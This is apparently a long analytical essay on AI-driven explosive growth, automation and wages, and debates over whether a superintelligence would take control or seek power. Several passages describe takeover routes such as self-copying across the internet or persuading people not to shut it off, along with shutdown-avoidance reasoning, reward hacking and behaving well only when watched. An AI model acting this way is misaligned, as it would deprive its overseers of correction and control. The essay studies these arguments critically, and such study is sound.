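They start from two trends. The computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. Together, these would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent. They call this 600 times faster, a figure they get by dividing the AI's annual percentage increase, 2,400, by the human one, 4. Measured by doubling time, it is about 80 times faster, since AI research effort would double roughly every two and a half months and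 human effort doubles roughly every eighteen years.

Growth in AI research effort hardly matters while AI does little of the world's research. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to contribute as much as people do within two decades, and from then on total research effort would grow nearly as fast as AI research effort. Making a century of progress in a decade would take far more than ten times the effort, because research has diminishing returns. Using a standard research equation, they estimate that effort would have to be about 600 times as great by the end of the decade, which means almost doubling every year.

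Their conservative scenario easily exceeds this. It assumes that training runs have stopped growing and that AI does not accelerate its own improvement, but research effort still grows fivefold a year. Over ten years, that is a ten-million-fold increase, enough for more than three hundred years of progress at today's pace. One passage in the paper gives the increase as ten billion, which doesn't match the stated rate.

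The argument is weakest on laboratory work. Drug trials take time and equipment costs money, however much thinking AI can do. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required increase in effort to 10,000-fold. But a fixed allowance assumes that enough thought can always make up for too few experiments. If some experiments are indispensable, there is a limit to progress that even ten million times as much thinking could not overcome. They reply that AI would design much better experiments, replace some with simulations and eventually use robots to run more of them. They are also right that mathematics and computer science could advance by a century even if medicine did not advance at all, but that would change most people's lives much less than the last century did.

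They also expect an "industrial explosion". If robots could build robots, factories and power stations, the supply of human labour would no longer limit industrial output, which might then double every few years or even months.

The Forethought paper is mainly about the problems that would arrive together. To show how quickly they would come, it imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in one decade. In that timeline, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb explodes about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. A future decade at that pace might bring engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized armed drones, far larger nuclear arsenals, dictators with armies that never disobey, and claims to territory in space. Governments would also have to decide whether digital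 minds have rights. AI could advise them, but elections, treaties and public debate would still take about as long as they do now.

### Looking for signs in the data

William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, asked what an economy approaching such an explosion would look like. His model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", meaning computers and software that improve rapidly. Growth depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, computers replace labour easily, their share of income rises and growth keeps accelerating. If σ is below 1, growth slows towards the pace of labour, the slower input. In one of his simulations, with σ at 1.25 and computers improving by 10 per cent a year, growth explodes after about 70 years.

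He then checked six signs against American data, counting growth of 20 per cent a year as a singularity.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data showed |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (σ above 1) | Unclear, since σ was close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | No. It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1 per cent a year in 2000–14 |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but slowly enough to put a singularity around 2100 |
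| Capital is growing faster than output, at an increasing rate | No |
| Information technology is a growing share of capital | Yes, but a singularity would be more than a century away |
| Official statistics are missing a surge in productivity | No |

The tests are good evidence that no growth explosion was under way by the mid-2010s, when most of the data end. They are much weaker evidence about what comes next, because Nordhaus extrapolated from computers that helped people with their work, while the argument for explosive growth concerns machines that could do all of it.

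### Weak links

Hard-to-automate tasks limit how much AI can speed up any kind of work, just as they do in AI research. If 20 hours of a 100-hour job cannot be sped up, people can finish at most five times as many jobs as before, however fast AI does the rest.

A whole economy has more room to adapt, because it can use more of what has become cheap and less of what is still scarce. In a model that Erdil and Besiroglu use, AI makes most tasks practically free, and all the labour moves to the fraction f that remains. Written in terms of σ, which here describes substitution between tasks, output is then multiplied by

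(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

If f is one-fifth and no substitution is possible (σ = 0), the formula gives the same fivefold limit. If σ is one-half, the limit is 25-fold. Spread over ten years, a fivefold increase means growth of about 17 per cent a year, and a 25-fold increase means about 38 per cent. Whether growth is explosive therefore depends on a fairly modest difference in σ. As a guide, Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for capital and labour in the United States. However, the formula overstates AI's effect because it assumes that AI supplies unlimited work on every task it can do.

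Economists call the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links". The best-known proponent of the idea is Charles Jones, whose equation for research underlies the models of AI self-improvement. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts his observation that people now have about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s on their desks, but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. The American economy kept growing at about 2 per cent a year throughout that period.

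*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates how much automation has contributed to growth. In its model, either a machine or a person can do each task, but output needs every task. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They also estimate that 87 per cent of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have occurred if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950. They asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic".

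They then ran the model forward. If AI continues the broad pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes an earlier draft in which output is just 4 per cent higher by 2040. If instead the whole economy comes to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes and incomes become infinite around 2060. Growth accelerates slowly at first because the last weak links hold it back.

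Weak links delay explosive growth in this model but don't rule it out. The dispute is largely about when machines will be able to do the last essential tasks, and both scenarios base their pace of automation on what happened before today's AI. Bayesian Investor objects to that basis in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), reporting that growth in the fastest scenario reaches 13 per cent by 2040 and predicting at least 30 per cent because automation will come sooner. Jones and Tonetti have better evidence about the past, but neither of their scenarios would apply if AI became able to do nearly all research and office work within a few years.

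AI could be dangerous even if economic growth stayed slow. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that weak links may delay the benefits of AI and bring forward its dangers, because production needs every link in a chain of tasks to work, while an attacker has to break only one. An AI that was superhuman only at programming might add little to output but still help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

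### How quickly institutions adopt new technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even very capable AI would take decades to transform the economy. After a method is invented, companies must turn it into useful products, and people and institutions must then reorganise their work around them. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned whole buildings and production lines, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread similarly, and especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous and regulators demand evidence.

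Adoption since 2025 has been much faster than that in at least one industry. AI already writes most of the code at the companies that build it, and Chan and colleagues report that some of their research staff now delegate all their coding. But these companies are the easiest case, because they build the tools, know their own work well and can test a program in seconds. Their experience is weak evidence of how quickly hospitals, courts or building sites will adopt AI. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI superior to people in general might not speed up technology much, because experiments, regulation and the need to build supply chains for specialised materials could hold it back.

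The comparison with electricity is also limited because a sufficiently capable AI, unlike an electric motor, could plan the reorganisation of a factory, write the software and train the staff. New firms could also start with AI workers and take customers from slower rivals. Neither development would remove the need for licences or clinical trials. On present evidence, AI seems more likely to spread very unevenly than at a uniformly slow or fast pace.

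AI researchers' forecasts don't settle the matter. In a large 2023 survey, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that full automation also requires the economy to put the machines to use. A 69-year delay would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption will be slow. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that more than half of the participants in the same survey gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. It is hard to see how technology could advance that fast if the economy took two generations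 to adopt the machines driving the progress.

Economists' forecasts for the next decade are much lower. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and an estimate of 0.7 points in a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. An extra 0.7 points a year would be a welcome improvement in an economy growing at 2 per cent, but nowhere near a new industrial revolution.

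### Wages when machines can do everything

Automation lowers wages by reducing demand for the people whose tasks it takes over, and raises them by making the remaining tasks more valuable. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson gives the example of the car, which reduced the pay of saddle makers but increased that of machinists and designers. So far the gains have mostly outweighed the losses. As long as output is limited by tasks that machines can't do, people who can do those tasks may become very well paid.

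Full automation removes that protection. Suppose an AI does an accountant's work as well as any accountant and costs $15,000 a year to run. An employer then has no financial reason to pay a person more. If the cost halves every two and a half years, roughly the rate at which hardware was getting cheaper in the early 2020s, it falls below $1,000 within ten years. The accountant's wage has to fall with it, unless some clients will pay extra for a human.

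Output can grow rapidly while wages fall, because the machines that push wages down also produce more. At 30 per cent annual growth, the economy becomes almost 14 times as large in a decade. If wages began as two-thirds of all income and the total wage bill halved over that decade, wages would end up as about 2.4 per cent of income. The rest would go to the owners of computers, land and businesses.

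Wages can be high even when labour's share of income is small. In Nordhaus's simulation, almost all income eventually goes to capital, yet wages are tripling every year by year 80, because computers replace labour easily but never completely. Wages depend on whether people can still do anything that machines can't do as well and more cheaply. Hanson concludes that if they can't, most people could not live on their wages.

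He thinks even a small part of the new wealth would let everyone live comfortably. But that wealth would have to reach people as rent, dividends or government benefits, and the Forethought paper notes that ownership of capital is already much more unequal than income. People who owned nothing would depend on whoever controlled the machines, or on a government that could tax them.

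## Would humans stop being the dominant species? Arguments from comparison and from the nature of power

Taxing the machines, or owning shares in them, helps people only if people still control them. The best-known argument that they would not starts from gorillas. A gorilla is far stronger than a person, yet gorillas survive only where people leave them enough forest and don't shoot them. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that humanity's fate would come to depend on a superintelligent machine in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), named this the gorilla problem, and Turing's 1951 remark about machines taking control relied on much the same idea. The argument runs:

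1. People control what happens to gorillas because people are more intelligent.
2. A superintelligence would be much more intelligent than people.
3. So a superintelligence would control what happens to people.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave a fuller version, which he called the "second species" argument, in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). He claimed that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, their goals will conflict with human ones, and they will gain control of humanity's future. The comparison with apes mainly supports the last claim.

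The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers this the most succinct argument for AI risk, and sometimes shortens it to the advice that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. He also calls it "very far from airtight logic". For the comparison to work, all of the following would have to be true:

- Intelligence is what gave people control over other apes.
- A further gain in intelligence would bring a further gain in control.
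- A superintelligence could turn its intelligence into power over the physical world.
- It would act as one agent, or as many that cooperate, with aims of its own.
- People's advantages over gorillas, such as designing the AI themselves, would not save them.

### Intelligence or culture

Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for nearly all of that time people had roughly today's brains but no control over the fate of gorillas, so something other than brains must have made the difference. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2016), in a set of lecture slides, attributes human success to culture and writes, "It's not our intelligence." People inherit solutions that few could work out alone, including pulleys, the wheel and systems for counting. They get much smarter between the ages of two and a half and 25, while apes do not. Larger and better-connected populations also produce more complex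 tools, which Henrich attributes to their working as "collective brains". Hanson similarly thinks that human brains differ from those of other primates mainly in letting people pass on innovations.

If they are right, being cleverer than any individual human would not be enough to give a machine the power over humanity that humans have over gorillas. But AI can also benefit from culture. Language models learn from a large part of what people have written, and copies of a model can share what they learn far more quickly than people can. Chan and colleagues estimate that one company could run the equivalent of millions of researchers, which would be a very large, well-connected population. The cultural objection therefore makes a takeover by a lone genius machine less plausible, but it does little to rule out a takeover by a society of AI workers.

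*Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) questions how much further intelligence can go. It argues that people made a leap that can happen only once, from having no theories of the world to having many. Going from no understanding of evolution to modern biology was a bigger change than any later refinement could be. A superintelligence might know far more biology than people do, but people, unlike gorillas, would understand at least some of it.

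People have often conquered others who understood the world perfectly well, so understanding it offers only limited protection. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a warning that if only one country had superintelligence, it could overpower others as completely as the conquistadors overpowered the Aztecs. Both sides in that war had the same kind of brain. But the Spanish also had many thousands of Indigenous allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population. The example suggests that a modest technological lead can be very dangerous but may not be enough for conquest without local help.

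The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects that humans and chimpanzees are a sample of one, and compares chimpanzees with leopards instead. Chimpanzees are presumably more intelligent, but leopards prey on them. Greater intelligence may bring dominance only above some threshold, such as the ability to build on what earlier generations learned. AI that learns from human writing may well be above that threshold already.

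### Turning intelligence into power

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, also object to equating intelligence with power. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that humans have it because of technology. An AI's makers can limit its power by restricting its access to money and machinery, requiring human approval for important actions, and keeping a way to shut it down. Even a highly intelligent AI may be unable to escape these limits.

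A superintelligence would also be unable to predict some things. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon imagines a general who chooses between routes of attack by privately tossing a coin. No AI would have the information to know the route before the order goes out. For similar reasons, Fearon doubts that AI could reliably predict whether two countries will be at war in a few years.

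But an AI might get power that nobody meant to give it. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence could copy itself across the internet or persuade people not to switch it off. They also cite the suggestion that it could send foreign governments its source code, with engineering instructions and a promise of world domination.

People might also give a superintelligence power because it is profitable. A company that checks every action its AI takes will be slower than a rival that does not. Withholding power therefore works only if nearly everyone who can build such a system is willing to withhold it. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on human-level general AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that intelligence alone does not give a system control. Whether it gains control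 in practice depends on how much power people hand over, and that amount is rising quickly at Anthropic, where AI already leads about a quarter of research and development work.

### One agent or many services

The engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether there would be a second species. His report *Reframing Superintelligence*, which the Future of Humanity Institute published in 2019, describes advanced AI as a collection of services that each do a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and then stop. Together, the services could do everything people can do, including developing new services, without any one of them having long-term plans. A city that wanted a bridge could order designs from several services, have others check them for faults, and make the final choice itself. Drexler accepted that automated research might cause an intelligence explosion, but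 argued that the most direct path to one did not require a general-purpose agent that rewrites itself.

The market has since moved some way from Drexler's model. Companies now sell general-purpose agents that pursue a goal through many steps, because customers find them useful. Ngo expected this partly for a technical reason, which he gives in the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*. He argues that many training environments reward the pursuit of goals, and that some of those goals will become larger in scope than the ones in training. But today's agents mostly work on tasks that people give them, and they stop when the task is done, so Drexler's model still describes part of what they do.

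People could still lose control in a world of AI services. Many limited systems could have a combined effect that none of them aimed at. And even if the services did exactly what their users asked, whoever could buy the most of them might become very powerful.

### Designing a successor

People decide what AI to build and can test it before they use it, whereas gorillas had no say in how humans evolved. Animals evolved intelligence because it helped them survive and reproduce, so it is unsurprising that clever animals often compete for dominance. AI's makers can choose other aims for it. *The Selfish Machine*, a forum essay, describes the usual assumption that intelligence and survival are "decoupled" in AI.

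Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, disagrees. He argues that companies and armies will keep and copy the systems that compete best, and that this form of natural selection will favour selfish ones. An academic paper, also called *The Selfish Machine*, grants that AI development in a competitive economy would meet the minimal conditions for natural selection: systems vary, new ones inherit features from old ones, and some do better than others. But it does not accept Hendrycks's argument as it stands, because when people do the selecting, the result can be quite docile, as when breeders turned wolves into dogs. Dog breeders, though, had thousands of years, and their animals could not work out what the breeders wanted to see. Designing AI systems gives people a real advantage, but the size of that advantage depends on whether they can give an AI the goals they intend.

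### How a lead could become dominance

To dominate everyone else, an AI or a country that controls one would need a decisive strategic advantage. Amadori and colleagues describe how believers in such an advantage expect it to arise. First, AI takes over AI research, so the developer with the best AI also improves its AI the fastest. That developer then uses its AI to develop weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's command systems, or robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Finally, it uses those weapons, or threatens to, to force all rival AI programmes to stop. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months might be enough, because that could be the difference between roughly human-level AI and substantially better AI.

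Whether a short lead would really grow depends on the kind of growth. Suppose two rivals follow the same path, with one six months behind the other. If AI doubles in quality every year, the leader's AI is always about 1.4 times as good as the follower's. The absolute gap widens, but the ratio never changes. The ratio rises only if growth is faster than exponential. In the earlier example of such growth, where A would become infinite after four years, it rises like this:

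| Years since the leader started | Leader's A | Follower's A | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 5.3 | 3 |
| 3.875 | 32 | 6.4 | 5 |

Growth can't continue like this indefinitely. Once the leader's AI levels off, the follower catches up six months later, unless the leader has already used its advantage. The leader therefore has limited time to design weapons, build them and defeat its rivals.

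Several things could make that time too short. Spies might steal the leader's methods. Factories take time to build, and Fearon adds that even a brilliant plan for a drone swarm requires thousands of small decisions by people and departments with different goals. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says innovation consists mostly of many small improvements, with an occasional bigger one. If so, a single project would struggle to out-innovate the rest of the world combined. Hanson also put human-level AI at least a century away, which now looks much too long, but his point about small improvements doesn't depend on the date.

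Hanson doubts that one project will suddenly take over. Hanania reports in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that Hanson still expects artificial life to conquer the Earth eventually.

### Could superintelligence overcome nuclear weapons?

Nuclear weapons may be the biggest obstacle to a decisive strategic advantage. Fearon points out that North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet no country can safely invade it. Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side usually won a war between great powers. Fearon compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. Even enormous economic growth would not let a country escape this contest.

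A country could escape it only with a first strike that destroyed all its enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. In a first strike, the country would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. A plan with 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 per cent reliable, would have only a 37 per cent chance of every step working.

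A perfect missile defence would be even harder to build, and it would not stop a bomb that arrived by smuggler's boat or underwater drone. The threatened country could also respond while the defence was being developed. Russia has worked on a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, countries could move their missile submarines into large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

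Fearon admits that his argument would fail if AI could control people's minds, but he complains that discussion becomes pointless if people can assume AI has any ability that physics allows. Rendall and colleagues reply that something isn't improbable just because it is hard to imagine. People once had no idea that viruses existed, yet biological warfare became a real danger. They suggest that speculating about how a superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

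This reply is a good reason not to treat Fearon's conclusion as certain, but it can't show that he is wrong, because it applies equally to any claim about what a superintelligence could not do. Fearon has the better case on the methods that anyone can currently describe.

However, his case has limits. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the rest would have to rely on allies. Fearon accepts that AI could help an attacker take territory from a country without nuclear weapons. He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that act for themselves. Nuclear weapons deter governments by threatening their cities. An AI has no cities, but it might need data centres and power stations, which people could threaten.

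### Three dangers of a race

A belief in decisive strategic advantage can be dangerous even if it is false. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. Disempowerment here means that either the Communist Party loses power or China stops being a great power. A government that expected this would have strong reasons to race for superintelligence or to sabotage its rival.

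Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in such a race between the United States and China. The first is that an American government that starts a race to stay ahead might lose it.

The second is war. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so each side might overestimate its own strength. Faster weapons would leave leaders less time to think, and a country that was falling behind might let machines decide when to launch. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, which automated part of the launch process, is a precedent. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would start a nuclear war over research that still looked harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. Taiwan makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, which makes the dispute over the island even more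 dangerous.

The third danger is that both countries lose control of the AI. Racing leaves less time for safety research and makes cooperation on it harder. Aschenbrenner argues instead that a country with a comfortable lead could give up part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would choose to slow down. Aschenbrenner's plan could work only if the lead were large, and trying to gain a large lead would alarm China.

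They also argue that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public, so American talk of a race might create one. They recommend sharing safety research with rivals, and compare this to the United States telling the Soviet Union during the Cold War about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Their argument is persuasive partly because it works whether or not Fearon is right, since the prize is much smaller than the racers think if he is, and the AI may be the winner if he is not.

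### Would people lose whatever power AI gained?

Even if AI systems became very powerful, people would not necessarily become powerless. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek and gain a great deal of power, and asks what people would lose. He finds that the answer depends on which of two things "power" means.

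Power-over is the ability to make others do things they would not otherwise do. A good basketball coach has it over the players, who agree to it and benefit from it. Bales calls power-over "domination" when it is illegitimate, and someone always loses from it. Power-to is the ability to do a wide range of things. A researcher who cures cancer and becomes rich gains power-to, and so do the patients, who can live longer and do more.

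The usual argument that AI would seek power is that money and other resources help with almost any goal. That is an argument about power-to, so it does not follow that people would lose anything. Bales then looks at three ways in which they might:

- **Domination.** AI systems use illegitimate power over people. An AI that controlled a city's electricity could force engineers to maintain its data centres by threatening a blackout.
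- **Incapacitation.** People lose the ability to build good lives for themselves. AI systems might cover so much farmland with solar panels that most families could not afford food, without ever giving anyone an order.
- **Disenfranchisement.** Humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. Bales imagines people keeping most of the Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy. People might live very well but have no say in almost everything that happened.

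These losses can occur separately. The rich citizens in the earlier example had lost their influence, because their votes and strikes no longer mattered, but they could still live comfortably.

AI systems might want power over people either to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Both reasons apply only if AI is strong enough to control people but weak enough to need or fear them, a range that Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone". A much more capable AI would have little reason to rule people, although it would also have less reason to avoid harming them. *The Earthling's secret weapon* (Levy, 2016) suggests that AIs would have a lasting reason to want people to flourish, because people would contribute valuable diversity to the pursuit of knowledge.

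Within the Goldilocks zone, AI might still do better by trading than by using force. Countries often buy what they could try to seize, because even the winner of a war can suffer heavy losses. People could also fight back with the help of any AI systems that remained on their side.

An AI that always wanted more resources might incapacitate people by taking the ones they need to live, even if they were neither useful nor threatening to it. This risk depends heavily on the scope of the AI's goals. An AI that wants to make as much money as possible, for ever and by any means, might have a use for the world's farmland, but one whose only goal is to give advice on one share purchase within the next minute has no use for it.

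Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI becomes far more capable than people and pursues unlimited goals on a very large scale. He considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative and is inclined to be sceptical. His analysis also shows why the gorilla argument can't establish what would happen to people. Logging, mining and hunting have killed many gorillas, but conservationists have helped the number of mountain gorillas recover to over a thousand. Humans dominate gorillas in both cases, so the comparison is a good reason to think that people could lose their dominance, but not a basis for predicting what a superintelligence would want to do with them.

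## Would a superintelligence kill people or leave them alive? Arguments from its goals

To predict how a superintelligence would treat people, most writers start from what it would want. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out an early version of the argument in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in 2012. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical debate, call it the Problem of Power-Seeking. With the step from losing control to dying added, it goes like this:

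1. A superintelligent AI will pursue goals.
2. Those goals could be almost anything, and nobody yet knows how to make sure they are good ones.
3. Whatever the goals are, the AI will probably achieve more of them if it has more resources and nobody shuts it down.
4. So it will seek resources and resist shutdown, even against people's wishes.
5. Because it is so capable, it will succeed, and people will lose control.
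6. People will then die, or live only as long as that suits the AI.

Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat such arguments as attempts to show that catastrophe is plausible, not that it is certain or even very likely.

### Would it have goals at all?

Carlsmith expects advanced AI to have goals because goals are useful, although a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and has no goals. A business owner, for example, would rather tell a system what to achieve than spell out every step. Like Ngo, Carlsmith also thinks that training on complex tasks might produce goals that developers never intended.

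A more theoretical reason comes from coherence arguments. Suppose a machine prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples. A trader could charge it a penny for each swap to a fruit it prefers, and repeat the cycle indefinitely. An advanced AI would presumably avoid such traps, and supporters conclude that it would maximise expected utility. It would give every outcome a score and always choose the action with the highest average score, weighted by probability. Critics reply that a system can avoid exploitation without maximising anything.

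Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, accepts that there are pressures for AI systems to have goals but doubts that these pressures lead to the dangerous kind. A thermostat has a goal of sorts, while a maximiser with the same goal might buy research laboratories and build a mining empire to keep one room at exactly 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Many useful systems could lie between the two. A robot that followed thousands of "if this, then that" rules might tidy a house reliably without looking for strange new ways to make it tidier. Customers might also prefer such a system if maximisers tend to cause damage, just as many employers prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who would do anything for the company.

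Like Bales, Grace thinks a short-term goal gives an AI little reason to take over the world. Companies now sell agents that pursue goals, but most stop when the task is done, which is very different from having long-term goals for the galaxy.

### Intelligence and strange goals

The orthogonality thesis holds that a machine could be extremely intelligent without being wise or kind, contrary to what some people hope. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at finding effective means to an end. That skill doesn't determine which end to pursue, so a superintelligence's only goal could in principle be to make paperclips.

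The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept the thesis for intelligence in this narrow sense, but argue that a machine able to threaten humanity would need a richer kind, including the ability to reflect on its goals and change them. Such a machine might decide that turning the world into paperclips was not a worthwhile goal. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without changing morally in this way. Reflecting on a goal also requires a standard to judge it by. People question their ambitions because they also care about their families, fairness or their health, but a machine that cared only about paperclips would have no other standard.

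*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that a paperclip maximiser could not be very intelligent, because an agent needs many values that balance one another to cope with an unpredictable world. Even if that is right, an AI could have many values and still give human lives little weight.

The bigger limitation of the orthogonality thesis is that it only concerns which goals are possible. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has pointed out that safety depends on the goals real systems end up with, which developers, training data and technical limits all constrain. So any argument that a superintelligence would have bad goals has to be based on how people train AI.

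Bales and colleagues describe two ways training can go wrong. First, developers may reward the wrong thing. In a boat-racing video game, they rewarded a system for scoring points, and it learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Second, the reward may be right, but the system may learn a goal that matches it only during training. Researchers trained another system to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to pick up shields for protection, and kept collecting them in places with no monsters. A more capable system might also behave well during training because it knows its developers are watching, in which case they could infer little about its goals from its good behaviour.

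### From useful to worth pursuing

Bostrom lists five convergent goals: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and gaining resources. Even an AI that wanted only to prove theorems could use money to hire assistants or buy computers, and it could prove nothing if someone switched it off.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that this reasoning tends to run together:

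- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would try to get it.
- They would try to get so much that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

The case for catastrophe depends on the last claim, which is much stronger than the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Even an agent with no scruples has to consider the drawbacks of gathering resources. If an AI's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, amassing resources first would delay the delivery.

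### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), is the best-known attempt to make the argument rigorous. They model the world as a finite set of states, each with a reward. At every step the agent chooses an action, which moves it to another state, possibly with some randomness. They then ask which choices are best for most ways of assigning the rewards.

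Suppose an agent can end up permanently in one of three states: switched off, in room A or in room B. It cares only about its average reward over an endless future, and the states are worth 1, 2 and 3 points in some order. Being switched off is worth the most in only two of the six possible orders, and in the other four the agent does better by staying on. With 999 rooms instead of two, being switched off would be best in only one case in a thousand. The general theorem uses the same idea. For every set of rewards that favours shutdown, swapping the rewards of two states gives a set that favours staying on, and there are usually many such swaps.

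They also define the power of a state s:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, with later rewards counting for less. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which is subtracted because the agent can no longer affect it. The average is over the possible sets of rewards, and γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. The fraction at the front keeps the result on a fixed scale. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently off has a power of 1/2, because it gets the same random reward forever, and that reward is 1/2 on average. An agent that can move straight to any of n states and stay there can choose the best one, so its power is n/(n + 1), which is 2/3 for two states and 9/10 for nine.

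Turner and colleagues proved that, in worlds with the right structure, the best policy for most sets of rewards is to keep options open and avoid shutdown. They only conjecture that the agent would gather resources at other agents' expense, and they say they don't yet understand when power-seeking would disempower others. Their theorems also describe perfect decision-makers in finite worlds, whereas real systems are imperfect and often can't see the whole situation. And "most" means most ways of shuffling the rewards, with each shuffle counted equally, which is not how developers choose rewards.

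Thorstad shows that the result depends heavily on how states are counted. Suppose developers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. Dreamland now has more states than the rest of the world, so the same theorem implies that most sets of rewards favour going there. Either this gives developers an easy way to make AI safe, or it fails because a clever AI would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to whether it would accept shutdown. He also notes that someone who meets an old lady has many more ways to harm her than to help her, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her.

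The theorems still show that an AI can have a reason to avoid shutdown without having human-like instincts. Predicting what a trained system will do takes further evidence about its goals.

### Choosing goals at random

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow grants Bostrom a great deal in *Instrumental Divergence*. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires. He finds that she is equally likely to choose either of two single courses of action, but that her choices probably show three biases when she has several options or a series of choices.

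Sia tends to avoid leaving things to chance. The expected value of an action with many possible results is an average over those results, so it is rarely the highest among the available actions.

She also tends to keep her present desires. Suppose she will later choose between prizes a and b, and changing her desires now would make her choose a. She could keep her desires and get a, keep them and get b, or change them and get a. If each of these results is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

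Finally, the superintelligence tends to choose actions that leave it more choices later. If it can take only one of ten prizes, offered one a day, there is a nine in ten chance that its favourite comes after the first day, in which case it waits.

None of the three biases is a bias towards survival or wealth. Gallow shows this with a game of Russian roulette in which Sia can stop at any time, but gets another choice each time she plays and survives. The bias towards more choices makes her more likely to play. He concludes that they give at best weak support to the view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

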